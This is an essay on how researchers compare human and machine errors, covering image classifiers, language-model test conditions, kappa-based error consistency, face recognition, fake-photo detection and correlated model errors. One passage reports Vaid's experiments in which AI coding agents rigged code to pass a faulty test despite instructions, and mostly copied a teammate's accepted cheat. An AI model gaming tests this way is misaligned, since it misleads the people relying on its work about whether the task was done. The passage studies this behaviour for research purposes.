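In their later experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues dropped the time limit and used much smaller changes, of 2 to 16 brightness steps. In one, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph, for example of an omelette, side by side. The researchers had altered one version to make classifiers more likely to label it "cat", and the other to make them more likely to label it "truck". Participants had to choose which version looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck. Because the pair stayed the same while the question changed, people could not score well just by picking the more distorted picture.

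The changes swayed people in the same direction as the classifiers, but much less. When the changes were only two steps, people chose the expected picture 52 percent of the time, which is reliably above the 50 percent expected by chance, given the number of participants. A classifier that wasn't used to make the changes chose it 85.3 percent of the time.

People hardly ever misnamed the altered pictures when asked directly what they showed. The experiment therefore found that people and classifiers share a sensitivity to the alterations, but not that the same conditions make both go wrong. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity arises because both respond to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. In support, they found a similar bias with two kinds of classifier built very differently. A stronger test would be to remove such patterns from the pictures and check whether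 the effects on people and classifiers both disappear.

Training classifiers on adversarial images can make them resist small changes, but four classifiers trained this way predicted people's choices only about as well as a coin toss in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026). Some researchers had hoped that this training would also make classifiers' judgements more human. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues generated 1,008 pictures on which two of the four classifiers favoured different labels, for instance "lion" and "golden retriever", and had 60 people choose between the same two labels with no time limit. The majority choice of other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0 to 86.8 percent of the time, compared with 48.6 to 51.3 percent for the classifiers.

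The classifiers' result is weaker evidence against them than it seems, because the test's design forced the four scores to average about 50 percent. When two classifiers always disagree, exactly one of them matches the person's choice. The test could have shown that one classifier was much more human-like than the others, but it didn't. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that the researchers had not used to make the pictures. These agreed with people 67.3 percent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 percent of the time. Generated pictures have no true label, so these figures measure agreement, not error. They do show that people and classifiers can disagree on pictures that people find fairly clear, even when both have the same two options and nobody is rushed.

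### Matching the test for language models

Language models face different obstacles. Millière and Rathkopf use experiments on grammar to show how much auxiliary demands, the parts of a test that lie outside the ability being tested, can matter. One way to test a model's grammar is to show it two numbered sentences, "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and ask which is better. Another is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. Hu and Frank tried both methods and found that comparing probabilities often gave better results. To answer the question, a model has to make a judgement about language and report it as "1" or "2", which it may do badly even if it reliably assigns higher probabilities to grammatical sentences.

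Millière and Rathkopf say that such a requirement counts as an auxiliary demand only if it makes performance worse and is conceptually separate from the ability in question. Judging sentences on request meets both conditions if the ability is keeping track of grammar. It fails the second if the ability is correcting a pupil's homework, because judging sentences is part of that ability. The model's probabilities also have no direct human counterpart, since nobody can measure them directly in a person. Comparing a model's probabilities with people's spoken judgements may still be fair under Firestone's third guideline, but it can't show that people and models make the same errors when asked to judge sentences.

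Sometimes people and models are prepared differently for a task. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on nested sentences, such as "The dog that the boys near the fence chase barks", where the last verb has to agree with a noun several words back. But only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced. This adjustment is easy to defend because the people had already received similar preparation.

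The dispute over whether language models can reason by analogy is harder to settle. Webb and colleagues reported that the models match or beat the average person on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" The last letter moves two places forward, so the answer is MNQ. Lewis and Mitchell gave models similar puzzles in a shuffled alphabet, and the models did worse. For example, in an alphabet that begins T, B, Q, F, L, R, H, D, if TBQ becomes TBL, then FLR becomes FLD. The rule is the same, but a solver can no longer rely on familiarity with the ordinary alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy.

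Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in a list, which the models did poorly unless they could run a computer program. People have to keep count too, but they can look back at the alphabet and move a finger along it. If counting is separate from the ability being tested, the failures are weak evidence about how well the models reason by analogy. Lewis and Mitchell could answer that moving a set number of steps along an unfamiliar order is part of what the puzzle tests.

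Two further tests could help decide between these explanations. In the first, researchers would print a number beside each letter for both people and models, which removes most of the counting from the analogy puzzles. In the second, they would ask both to find the letter two places after R, a counting task with no analogy. If Webb and colleagues are right, models will catch up with people on the first test and do badly on the second. If models count well but still fail the numbered puzzles, Lewis and Mitchell's explanation is more likely.

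A model's score also depends on how much computation it may do before it answers. A model produces each fragment of text in a fixed number of internal steps, and theoretical work shows that a model that has to answer at once cannot solve many problems that need a sequence of steps. If it writes out its reasoning first, it can use each intermediate result in the next step. Developers now train models to do this and can set how much text a model produces before it answers. The same model may therefore fail a problem when it can write only a little and solve it when it can write more, much as a student may fail a sum in their head and solve it on paper.

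It is unclear how much time or writing a model should be allowed to match a person's allowance, because ten seconds of human thought has little in common with ten seconds on a large computer, and words on paper have little in common with words in a model's reasoning. Researchers can instead test both people and models at several allowances and report how quickly the errors fall. If people stop making an error after a minute and a model still makes it at every allowance tested, lack of time is a poor explanation for the model's error. The same reasoning applies to people's errors, since people often have to answer survey questions quickly and without paper.

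### When an adjustment becomes an excuse

A researcher who keeps adjusting a test until the gap between people and a model closes can excuse any failure. If better instructions don't help, the researcher can try adding examples, allowing more time, or changing the answer format. Trying more versions also makes it more likely that one will produce a high score by chance. Suppose a model has a 70 percent chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and a researcher tries 20 wordings of the instructions, none of which changes that chance. The best of the 20 scores will on average be about 78 percent. If people score 78 percent with the only wording they saw, the researcher could wrongly report that fair conditions closed the gap.

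Adjustments can create a gap between people and machines in the same way. Dujmović and colleagues chose competing labels that they judged to share features with each picture, and people's agreement with the machine fell almost to chance. Zhou and Firestone chose labels at random, which gave people alternatives that were easy to rule out. Neither set was neutral, and a researcher who tried several sets could have reported whichever best supported their argument.

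Researchers can guard against this by applying the adjustment to both sides and by stating in advance what it is, why they are making it, and what result would count against it. If models get worked examples, people should get them too, unless they have already had equivalent training. The same adjustment can sometimes mean treating the two sides differently. Funke and colleagues tested people and their classifier on different patches, but they used the same rule to choose both sets, basing each side's patches on its own performance.

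Researchers should also publish the unadjusted result, because a school that uses a model with its ordinary settings will get the errors of the unadjusted test, even if the model could do better with better instructions. The cases of Nim Chimpsky and the classifiers that couldn't tell same from different partly answer the objection, since they show that generous adjustments don't always close the gap. But they are reassuring only if researchers also publish the adjustments that failed.

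### Experiments that test only machines

Many claims about shared errors rest on experiments that tested only machines. Researchers compare the results with older studies of people. This can work if the people and machines did nearly the same task, as in Hou and colleagues' comparison on psychological tests. It works much less well when the older studies provide only a general finding.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether AI agents copy one another's cheating. The agents were language models that could open files, write code and run tests. Each got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway,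 for instance by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

In the first experiment, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. In teams whose members could read one another's earlier work, 94 percent of agents who had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work. Vaid used one OpenAI model for most of the experiments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

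Vaid ran these machine experiments carefully, fixing the design, sample size and predictions before each one and varying one feature at a time. This exposed a difference between the instructions given to teams and those given to agents working alone. In the first round, before there was any teammate's work to see, 33 percent of team agents cheated. Their instructions said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, and the lone agents' instructions did not. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. The first-round cheating therefore came from the wording of the instructions, not from working in a team.

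No people took part, so Vaid compares the agents with people by citing older research on conformity, littering and the spread of disorder. That research found that people follow what others do and break rules more often after seeing signs that others have broken them. Vaid writes that the agents "behaved in much this way". This supports at most a loose version of the claim about shared conditions, that seeing a violation makes further violations more likely among both people and agents. It can't show that the two break rules at equal rates, because people who drop litter and agents that rig a programming test have had different opportunities, temptations and rules.

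It is also uncertain whether agents copy cheats for the same reason that people litter after seeing litter. An agent that sees a teammate's accepted cheat gets permission to cheat, but it also gets working code for a test that every honest attempt has failed. People who see litter don't learn how to drop it, so the littering studies can't separate these two explanations. Vaid's experiments support both. When an audit note said that the acceptance had been reversed, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent, which suggests that permission matters. But most agents still copied the cheat, and 59 of 172 cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected in nearly every case. Agents copied a cheat in all 84 cases when it came from a teammate and in 72 of 84 when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt, so much of the effect didn't depend on having a teammate.

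To run a matching experiment on people, researchers would need programmers able to solve the same problems, with the same rules, tools and option to stop and report a fault as the AI system. They would randomly assign the programmers to work alone or to see the same cheat marked as accepted, marked as rejected or unmarked. They would then score the code using the same definition of cheating, without knowing which group it came from. They would also have to check that participants had noticed the faulty test, because avoiding the cheat shows restraint only in someone who knew about the fault.

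Researchers can't make every condition identical for people and agents. An agent starts each problem with no memory of the last, but a person who has seen one faulty test will look for more, so each programmer should probably get only one problem. Programmers also care about pay and reputation. Researchers could vary the payment for passing the tests and see whether it changes how often people copy, instead of assuming that one amount matches whatever influences a model.

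The experiment would also need many human participants. With 84 programmers in each of two groups, researchers would detect a rise in cheating from 10 to 30 percent about nine times in ten. But the 90 percent confidence interval for that rise would be about 20 percentage points wide. Researchers could therefore say that people copy cheats too, but not that they do so as readily as a particular model.

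## Comparing errors item by item

Even under matched conditions, a person and a machine can have equal error rates but fail on different items. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced error consistency, now the standard measure for comparing people with image classifiers item by item. Its formula comes from Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to check how well two raters agree.

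### Calculating error consistency

The calculation ignores which answer each observer gave and uses only whether it was right. The observed agreement is the share of items on which both observers are right or both are wrong. Some of this agreement would occur by chance. If the observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂).

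Error consistency, or kappa, is the agreement beyond chance divided by the largest amount that perfect agreement would allow:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

If two observers each get 90 of 100 items right, the agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa then depends on how many errors they share.

| Items both get wrong | Items only one gets wrong | Observed agreement | Kappa |
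|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 18 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 0 | 20 | 0.80 | −0.11 |

Raw agreement is at least 80 percent in every row, even for observers who never fail on the same item, so correcting for chance is important.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives kappa a more intuitive meaning. If two observers are equally accurate, and the second copies the first on some items and answers the rest independently, kappa is the share of items copied. With a kappa of 0.44, copying on 44 of the 100 items would produce about 4.4 shared errors, and chance would add about 0.6 on the other 56, which gives the five in the table. Similar training or a few ambiguous questions could produce the same kappa without any copying.

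### Unequal accuracy, few errors and mixed difficulty

Kappa can't reach 1 if one observer is more accurate than the other. Suppose a person gets 5 of 100 items wrong and a machine gets 25 wrong. Even if the machine also gets those 5 wrong, the two disagree on 20 items, and kappa is only 0.27. A low kappa may therefore mean only that one observer is much more accurate. Kappa is 0 if only one observer makes errors, and undefined if neither does.

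Kappa is also very uncertain when there are few errors. In the example with five shared errors, a sixth would raise it from 0.44 to 0.56. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.73 with 100 items, and from about 0.35 to 0.54 with 1,000 items and the same proportions. Klein and colleagues found in simulations that the interval is still about 0.2 wide with 400 items, roughly as large as the gap that earlier research reported between people and machines. They advise using at least 1,000 items, difficult enough that observers get about 75 percent right. To compare several machines of different accuracy with people, the ideal test is one that people get half right, because kappa then equals the copied share however accurate the machine is.

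Mixing easy and hard items can also inflate kappa. Suppose two observers each get 95 percent of the clear pictures in a test right and 55 percent of the blurred ones, and half the pictures are blurred. If their errors are unrelated within each half, kappa is zero for each half but about 0.21 for the whole test. The overall figure is higher only because both observers err more often on blurred pictures. Researchers can avoid this by calculating kappa separately for each level of difficulty and then averaging the results.

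### How consistent people are with one another

People don't all fail on the same items either. The agreement between one person and another is called the noise ceiling, and it is the most we can fairly expect of a machine. If the kappa between two people is 0.33, a machine whose kappa with people is also 0.33 is as similar to a person as another person is, even though 0.33 is far below 1. Brain-Score, a public ranking of how closely models resemble the brain, therefore divides each model's kappa by the one between people. When people agree only slightly, though, small errors in the ceiling greatly change the result.

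Individual slips tend to cancel out in a majority vote, so both people and machines may agree with the majority of a large group more often than with any one member. When a machine is compared with a majority, the ceiling should therefore be based on how well one person agrees with the majority of the others, as in Reznik and colleagues' test of robust classifiers.

### Image classifiers and people

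Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 standard classifiers, the oldest from 2012, with ten people. Each person saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. One experiment used 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, like the cat in elephant skin. The researchers also tested CORnet-S, a network whose design imitates the brain's visual system.

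| Observers | Average kappa |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| A person and AlexNet, a classifier from 2012 | 0.080 |
| A person and ResNet-50, a standard later classifier | 0.068 |
| A person and CORnet-S | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and classifiers very likely use different strategies. The low values in the middle of the table are weaker evidence for this than they seem. If the shape counts as the right answer, people were right on about 78 percent of the pictures and ResNet-50 on 18 percent. With accuracies that far apart, kappa can't exceed about 0.12, so 0.068 is more than half the maximum. The network modelled on the brain and the ordinary one failed on mostly the same pictures, and their agreement is stronger evidence because both were right on 18 percent.

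The same caution applies to the encouraging kappa of 0.195 between people and a classifier trained to rely much more on shape. The classifier may share more of people's particular errors, but relying on shape would also have brought its accuracy closer to theirs, which raises the maximum possible kappa.

Klein and colleagues later calculated confidence intervals for a larger benchmark, in which 52 models and several people classified distorted photographs. People were still more consistent with one another than the models were with people. But every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking, and on Brain-Score any of the top ten models could have ranked second. The data are therefore much better evidence of a gap between people and these models than of one model being more human-like than another.

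Newer classifiers are far more accurate. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test because models trained on web pictures have already seen ordinary blur and noise. It used six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs or covering it with small stickers. Nineteen people gave 11,400 answers and were right 47 percent of the time on average. The best person scored 55 percent and the best model 67.5 percent.

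Kappa between the models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 in the results chart, though the main text gives 0 to 0.4. Li and colleagues conclude that the models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like. They suspect, for instance, that models identify some sticker-covered objects from bits of background that people don't use. On those pictures, the best model was right 53 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the best person.

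But each picture in LAION-C got only one human answer, so the test has no noise ceiling. If two people would have had a kappa of 0.45 on these pictures, the most human-like model already agrees with people as closely as they agree with one another, but if they would have had 0.8, it is still far from that level. The comparison also seems to pool five strengths of distortion, so some of the agreement may only reflect that nearly everyone gets the most distorted pictures wrong. Collecting a second human answer for each picture would settle the first doubt, and reporting each strength separately would settle the second.

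Difficulty for people can also predict difficulty for machines better than the reverse. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied 13 classifiers trained on labels from online workers, about 18 percent of which were wrong. Every classifier was more accurate than the workers. Pictures that people took longer to label or disagreed on were also harder for the classifiers, but pictures that were hard for the classifiers were only slightly harder for people. As the share of other classifiers that got a picture right rose, accuracy rose with a slope of 1.00 for classifiers and 0.08 for people.

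The classifiers had learned from thousands of wrong labels, yet they mostly made the same mistakes as one another and different ones from the workers. Many of the workers' errors may have been careless clicks, which can't be predicted from a picture. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that machines inherit human errors by learning from human answers.

### What shared errors say about strategy

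Geirhos and colleagues regard consistent errors as necessary for showing that two observers use the same strategy, but not sufficient, because different methods can give identical results. For example, the algorithms Quicksort and Mergesort sort a list in different steps but always return the same result.

The claim that consistent errors are necessary holds only for errors that come from the strategy itself. Two clerks may add columns of figures by the same method and each make an occasional slip. Their slips would fall on different columns, so kappa would be close to zero. A low kappa between a person and a machine is therefore most informative when kappa between people is high, because human errors on those items are then evidently not just slips.

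### Giving the same wrong answer

Kappa counts two observers as agreeing even when they give different wrong answers. A stricter measure is how often they give the same wrong answer on the items they both get wrong. If a test has only two options, the measures don't differ in this respect, because each item has only one wrong answer.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applied the stricter measure to published results from two large sets of multiple-choice questions. On the first set, 71 language models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with one third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42 percent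 of the time, compared with 13 percent expected at random.

Picking at random is a low standard, however, because question writers try to make some wrong options tempting. If one wrong option attracts three quarters of all wrong answers and the other two share the rest equally, two observers with nothing else in common will agree about 59 percent of the time when both are wrong. The 60 percent figure therefore shows that models' wrong answers are far from random, but not that models agree more than people would. Testing that would require the same calculation for pairs of people on the same questions. In Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk's comparison of models with students, models often chose the students' most common wrong answer, which suggests that some options attract both.

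The stricter measure also discards every item that only one observer gets wrong. Two observers could therefore score 100 percent by giving the same wrong answer to the only one of a thousand items that both got wrong. Researchers should report the stricter measure alongside kappa, or use a measure that combines the two. Kim and colleagues describe a combined measure by Goel and colleagues that corrects for accuracy, counts different wrong answers as disagreement and takes into account the probability a model assigns to each option.

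### What a human check can catch

Having people check a machine's work achieves little if they fail on the same items. In *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition*, Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo had two face-recognition systems and 162 people judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Three people judged each pair, and their average answer counted as the human answer.

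Kappa was 0.92 between the two systems and 0.47 among the people. But these figures measure agreement on the answers "same" and "different", not on errors, and accurate systems agree mostly because both are right. Two systems that each judge 95 percent of a balanced set correctly would have a kappa of 0.81 even if their errors were unrelated. Both systems had learned from the same collection of photographs, so systems trained on different photographs might agree less.

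When the systems failed to match two photographs of the same person, people tended to fail too, especially on pairs that both systems missed. But when the systems wrongly matched two different people, the human answer was wrong in only 4.8 percent of 126 cases. Human reviewers could therefore catch most of these false matches, which can lead to wrongful arrests, but would be less help in finding missed matches.

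Reviewers miss more false matches when the two people look very alike. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested 801 people on pairs of different faces that four commercial algorithms had scored as similar. People wrongly accepted 8.5 percent of the pairs that would pass only at a lenient security setting, and 21 percent of those that would pass even at a strict one.

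A strict setting is still safer overall. Suppose a system compares a million pairs of different people. A lenient setting that wrongly matches one pair in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches, and reviewers with an error rate of 8.5 percent would let through about 85 of them. A strict setting that wrongly matches one pair in 100,000 produces ten false matches, and reviewers would let through about two.

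At the strict setting, reviewers' error rates varied almost twofold between algorithms of similar accuracy. Edakoth and colleagues therefore suggest that buyers also consider how well people can catch an algorithm's errors. This advice is sensible, but each algorithm contributed only three pairs at each level of security, so a few unusual faces could explain the difference in error rates, even with many reviewers.

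### Telling real photographs from fakes

In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked 136 people and four image-capable language models from late 2025 to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. They collected 200 real photographs of the kind used as evidence in everyday disputes, such as pictures of a dented car or spoiled food, and had six image generators each produce a version of every one.

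Correctness on each picture correlated at 0.66 to 0.84 between models, but only at 0.26 to 0.34 between models and people. (This ordinary correlation equals kappa when two observers are equally accurate and is otherwise further from zero.) People judged 36 percent of the real photographs to be fake and 35 percent of the fakes to be real. The models judged 56 percent of the fakes to be real but never mistook a real photograph for a fake.

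The difference between the two sets of correlations is probably somewhat exaggerated. On average, fewer than two people judged each fake in the comparison, so the human result for each picture depended heavily on who happened to see it, which weakens any correlation with the models. The models also shared a strong tendency to answer "real", so all four were right on every real photograph, and this raised their correlation with one another. Tan and colleagues don't report how well individual people agreed, so here too the human–model correlations can't be compared with a ceiling.

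The models' shared failures matter most to anyone who hopes to catch fakes by consulting several of them. All four models missed the same 38.8 percent of the fakes. If each had missed fakes independently at the average model's rate, that figure would have been 9.9 percent. Most of the excess comes from differences between the image generators. On average, the models caught 98 percent of the fakes from one generator and 6 percent of those from another. The published detection rates imply that all four would have missed about 29 percent even if their misses had been unrelated among pictures from the same generator. The models mainly have trouble with the same generators, and agree less on individual pictures than the overall figures suggest.

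Adding people helps more than adding a similar model. People were right and most of the models wrong on 18.8 percent of the pictures, while the models were right and most people wrong on 10.4 percent. A court that investigated every disagreement would have to check about 29 percent of the pictures, and would still miss the 15.2 percent that both got wrong.

### Why copies of one model fail together

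Kim and colleagues found that language models were more likely to share wrong answers if they came from the same company, had the same basic design or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Buying models from several companies therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent.

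Copies of a single model are the extreme case, with a kappa of 1 if they always give the same answer to the same input. Even if randomness makes their answers differ, all copies have the same chance of failing on a given item, so if one copy gets a question wrong nine times in ten, most of the others will get it wrong too. People with the same training still differ in experience, knowledge and attention, so one may notice what another overlooks.

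Suppose three checkers each make errors on 10 percent of cases with two possible answers, and an office accepts the majority's answer. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 2.8 percent of cases. If the three are identical copies, it is wrong in 10 percent, so the extra two add nothing. Human checkers usually fall in between. If all three copied one checker's answer on a third of the cases and judged the rest independently, kappa for each pair would be 0.33 and the majority would be wrong in about 5 percent of cases.

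Shared errors also distort tests in which one model judges another's answers. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is judging will count the wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models that were less accurate than they were, especially models from the judge's own company. Choosing a judge from another company, as King and Worthington did for their comparison of reviews, should reduce the problem but may not remove it.

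Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms screened the same applicants for the same job, and each interviewed the top quarter of its own ranking. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3 percent of the applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20 percent got none. If all the firms used one model that always ranked applicants in the same order, 75 percent would get none.

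Not all of these rejections are errors, since some applicants may be unsuited to the job and good recruiters would agree about them. The simulation also compares models with random choice rather than with human recruiters, who share standards and prejudices. To find out whether 20 recruiters would shut out fewer suitable applicants than 20 models, researchers would need each recruiter's rankings of the same people and a measure of suitability independent of both the recruiters and the models.

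## From similar errors to similar causes

A tired driver and a navigation system with an old map can miss the same new turning. Sleep will help the driver and a new map will help the system, which shows that the causes differ. A claim that a person and a system share a cause of error therefore has to name something researchers could remove or change, and doing so has to affect the errors of both. "Both failed to process the road correctly" doesn't meet this standard, because it fits any missed turning.

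Two studies from 2026 went beyond comparing answers. Studdiford and Lupyan switched off parts of language models to see which parts made the models' answers resemble people's. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues reconstructed rules that people and models might have followed to reach their wrong answers.

### Everyday questions about cause and effect

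Studdiford and Lupyan gave 142 people and 46 language models short questions with two possible answers. In one, some soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader decides whether the soup gets colder or warmer. The right answer is "colder", because the soup isn't on the stove, but both people and models often chose "warmer". People were right 71 percent of the time across all 433 questions, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

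Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small model, followed the human pattern most closely, although it was right only 61 percent of the time. The questions fell into 22 groups by topic and format, and the groups that people found hard were mostly hard for Gemma too (a correlation of 0.89). Gemma matched people less closely on individual questions within a group. In 15 of the 22 groups, its answers correlated with one person's answers about as well as other people's answers did. But each group had only about 20 questions, so the significance test used to count these groups could easily miss a real difference.

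Stronger models were more accurate than people but matched them less closely. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90 percent of the time and GPT-5.2 87 percent. Their higher accuracy explains part of the weaker match, but the result still limits the conclusion. If a shared cause leads people and Gemma to choose "warmer", the stronger models either lack that cause or can override it. Studdiford and Lupyan suspect that further training made the difference, but they could not inspect these models' internals.

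People also make errors when they aren't paying attention. To check whether this explained the results, the researchers tested a second group of 70 people (49, according to the paper's methods section) and repeated some questions later in the session. The odds of getting a question wrong were 3.84 times as high if the person had already got it wrong once. For example, someone with a 25 percent chance of missing a question they had previously answered correctly would have a 56 percent chance of missing one they had previously answered wrongly. People also explained their repeated answers in writing, and some defended the wrong ones. The procedure isn't entirely clear, because the paper describes repeating only the questions that people had missed, which would leave nothing to compare them with. If the figures are right, inattention and guessing can't explain all the errors.

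Online participants may also paste questions into a chat assistant, which would make the "human" answers resemble a model's. The researchers collected the main data in January 2025, before AI agents that can fill in surveys became popular. They also measured how closely each participant's answers matched those of two models available at the time. A mixture of people and bots should produce two clusters, but a statistical test found no sign of a second one (p = 0.43). Large-scale cheating is therefore unlikely, though a handful of AI-written responses would not have formed a visible cluster.

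### Switching off parts of a model

A language model contains many attention heads, small components that pass information from earlier words to later ones. Studdiford and Lupyan also call them neurons, though that word usually means something smaller. To find out what each head responds to, they wrote six variants of every question. Three changed a detail that determines the answer, such as replacing "north" with "south", and three changed a detail that shouldn't matter, such as replacing a painting with a vase.

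They then ran the model on the original question but replaced one head's activity with its activity on a variant. They classed the head as content-sensitive if activity from the vase variant shifted the model's preference between the two answers more than activity from the "south" variant did, and as abstract if the "south" variant had the larger effect.

Next, they set the output of the most content-sensitive heads to zero and measured how well the model's preferences still correlated with human accuracy. In Gemma, the correlation fell quickly and was about 0.21 lower than when they zeroed the same number of random heads. Zeroing the most abstract heads lowered the correlation less than zeroing random ones. The pattern also held on average across the 15 models they analyzed this way, with a gap of about 0.12 between content-sensitive and random heads.

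Removing a head is a better test of its role than finding a correlation between its activity and the answers. In *COMPASS* (2026), a study of models solving short maths problems, the activity of some heads differed clearly between right and wrong answers, but altering those heads brought little or no improvement and sometimes made the answers worse.

Still, the experiment shows what makes the models resemble people, which is not quite the same as what makes them err. If the content-sensitive heads caused the errors, removing them should have corrected some. But across the 15 models, removing them lowered accuracy more than removing random heads did, though the estimate for Gemma alone was in the opposite direction. These heads may contribute to right answers as well as wrong ones, for example by linking a glass with breaking when Ali does knock it over.

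People and language models both tend to accept an invalid syllogism (a short argument with two premises and a conclusion) if its conclusion is believable. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) describes an experiment that came closer to removing the errors themselves. Researchers adjusted models' internal activity, which reduced the influence of believability and improved accuracy.

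An intervention that works in one model may fail in another. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) examined a task in which models only have to confirm what somebody believes but tend to check whether the belief is true. Reducing attention to the stated belief raised accuracy by 8.5 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, but the effects in eight other models were smaller, mixed or absent. Studdiford and Lupyan's use of 15 models is therefore a strength, although these were the top models in their test and not a random selection.

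### The human half of the claim

All of these interventions changed a model. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people also rely heavily on pattern matching, meaning that they respond to the whole familiar scene and not just to its abstract structure. However, the evidence for this is behavioural. Part of that evidence is that the activity of content-sensitive heads predicts which questions people find hard. But head activity and human accuracy both depend on the wording of the question, so one can predict the other even if people and models use the wording differently, just as umbrella sales can predict traffic jams because both depend on rain.

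A wrong answer also doesn't show that a person lacks abstract knowledge. Studdiford and Lupyan point out that the same person can step back and see the mistake, which illustrates the difference between performance and competence.

Researchers can, however, change the questions for both people and models. In a follow-up with 96 questions, Studdiford and Lupyan kept the scene constant and varied one noun. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79 percent of people correctly said that the coffee would get colder. When stew was on the table instead, fewer than 1 percent correctly said that it would get colder. Gemma's preferences correlated with human accuracy at 0.40 across these questions.

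A further test would use invented nouns, as in "the blicket is on the table." If a learned association between stews and stoves produces the errors, both people and models should make fewer of them with "blicket" than with "stew." If only people or only models improve, that association is not a shared cause.

### Wrong answers rebuilt as programs

LeGris and colleagues studied the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles with far more possible answers. In each puzzle, a few pairs of coloured grids demonstrate a hidden rule. The solver works out the rule and applies it to a new grid, building the answer cell by cell. In one puzzle, every shape turns blue except the odd one out, which turns red. The most common wrong answer was to colour the rightmost shape red, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third.

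The human answers came from an existing collection with more than 1,700 participants. LeGris and colleagues dropped blank grids, copies of grids shown in the puzzle, and larger grids with only one or two wrong cells, which were probably misclicks. That left 7,402 wrong attempts. The machine answers came from Qwen3.5-27B and from GPT-OSS-120B at three settings for how much reasoning the model writes before it answers.

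Their method starts from a short program that solves the puzzle correctly. A language model gets this program and one wrong answer, and proposes changes to a few lines that might make the program produce that wrong answer. A computer runs each altered program and keeps it only if its output matches the wrong answer, allowing one or two cells to differ on larger grids. In the puzzle above, changing "pick the least common shape" to "pick the rightmost shape" reproduces the usual mistake.

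The method reproduced 49 percent of the human errors and between 51 and 63 percent of the models' errors. On half of the puzzles, an exhaustive search of more than 16 million one-line changes reproduced only 26 percent of the human errors. The unexplained errors may need more changes, or may follow no rule. Some may also come from adding steps to the correct rule, which the method can hardly represent because it replaces lines and never inserts them.

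The same restriction biases the method towards short programs, as does its deletion of any line that no longer affects the output. This matters because one of the main findings is that people and models follow rules that are too simple. As a control, LeGris and colleagues ran the procedure on correct answers. On the puzzles with hand-written programs, the programs for correct answers were 5.2 percent shorter than the originals, while those for human errors were 19.1 percent shorter. They use the difference of 13.9 percentage points to estimate how much people themselves simplify.

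That estimate may be too high. The original program already produces the correct answer, so the procedure can leave it mostly unchanged, whereas every wrong answer requires a change that may make other lines redundant. A stricter control would use wrong answers that nobody reached by reasoning. To check the method, the team had already made 2,375 of these by altering programs mechanically, and it could measure how much those programs shrink.

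| | Puzzles solved | Errors reproduced | Simplification beyond the control, in points | Errors from using the wrong feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59.9% | 52.5% | 13.9 | 45.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 62.8% | 29.3 | 42.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 59.3% | 23.3 | 49.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 54.4% | 18.6 | 61.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 51.5% | 11.9 | 63.7% |

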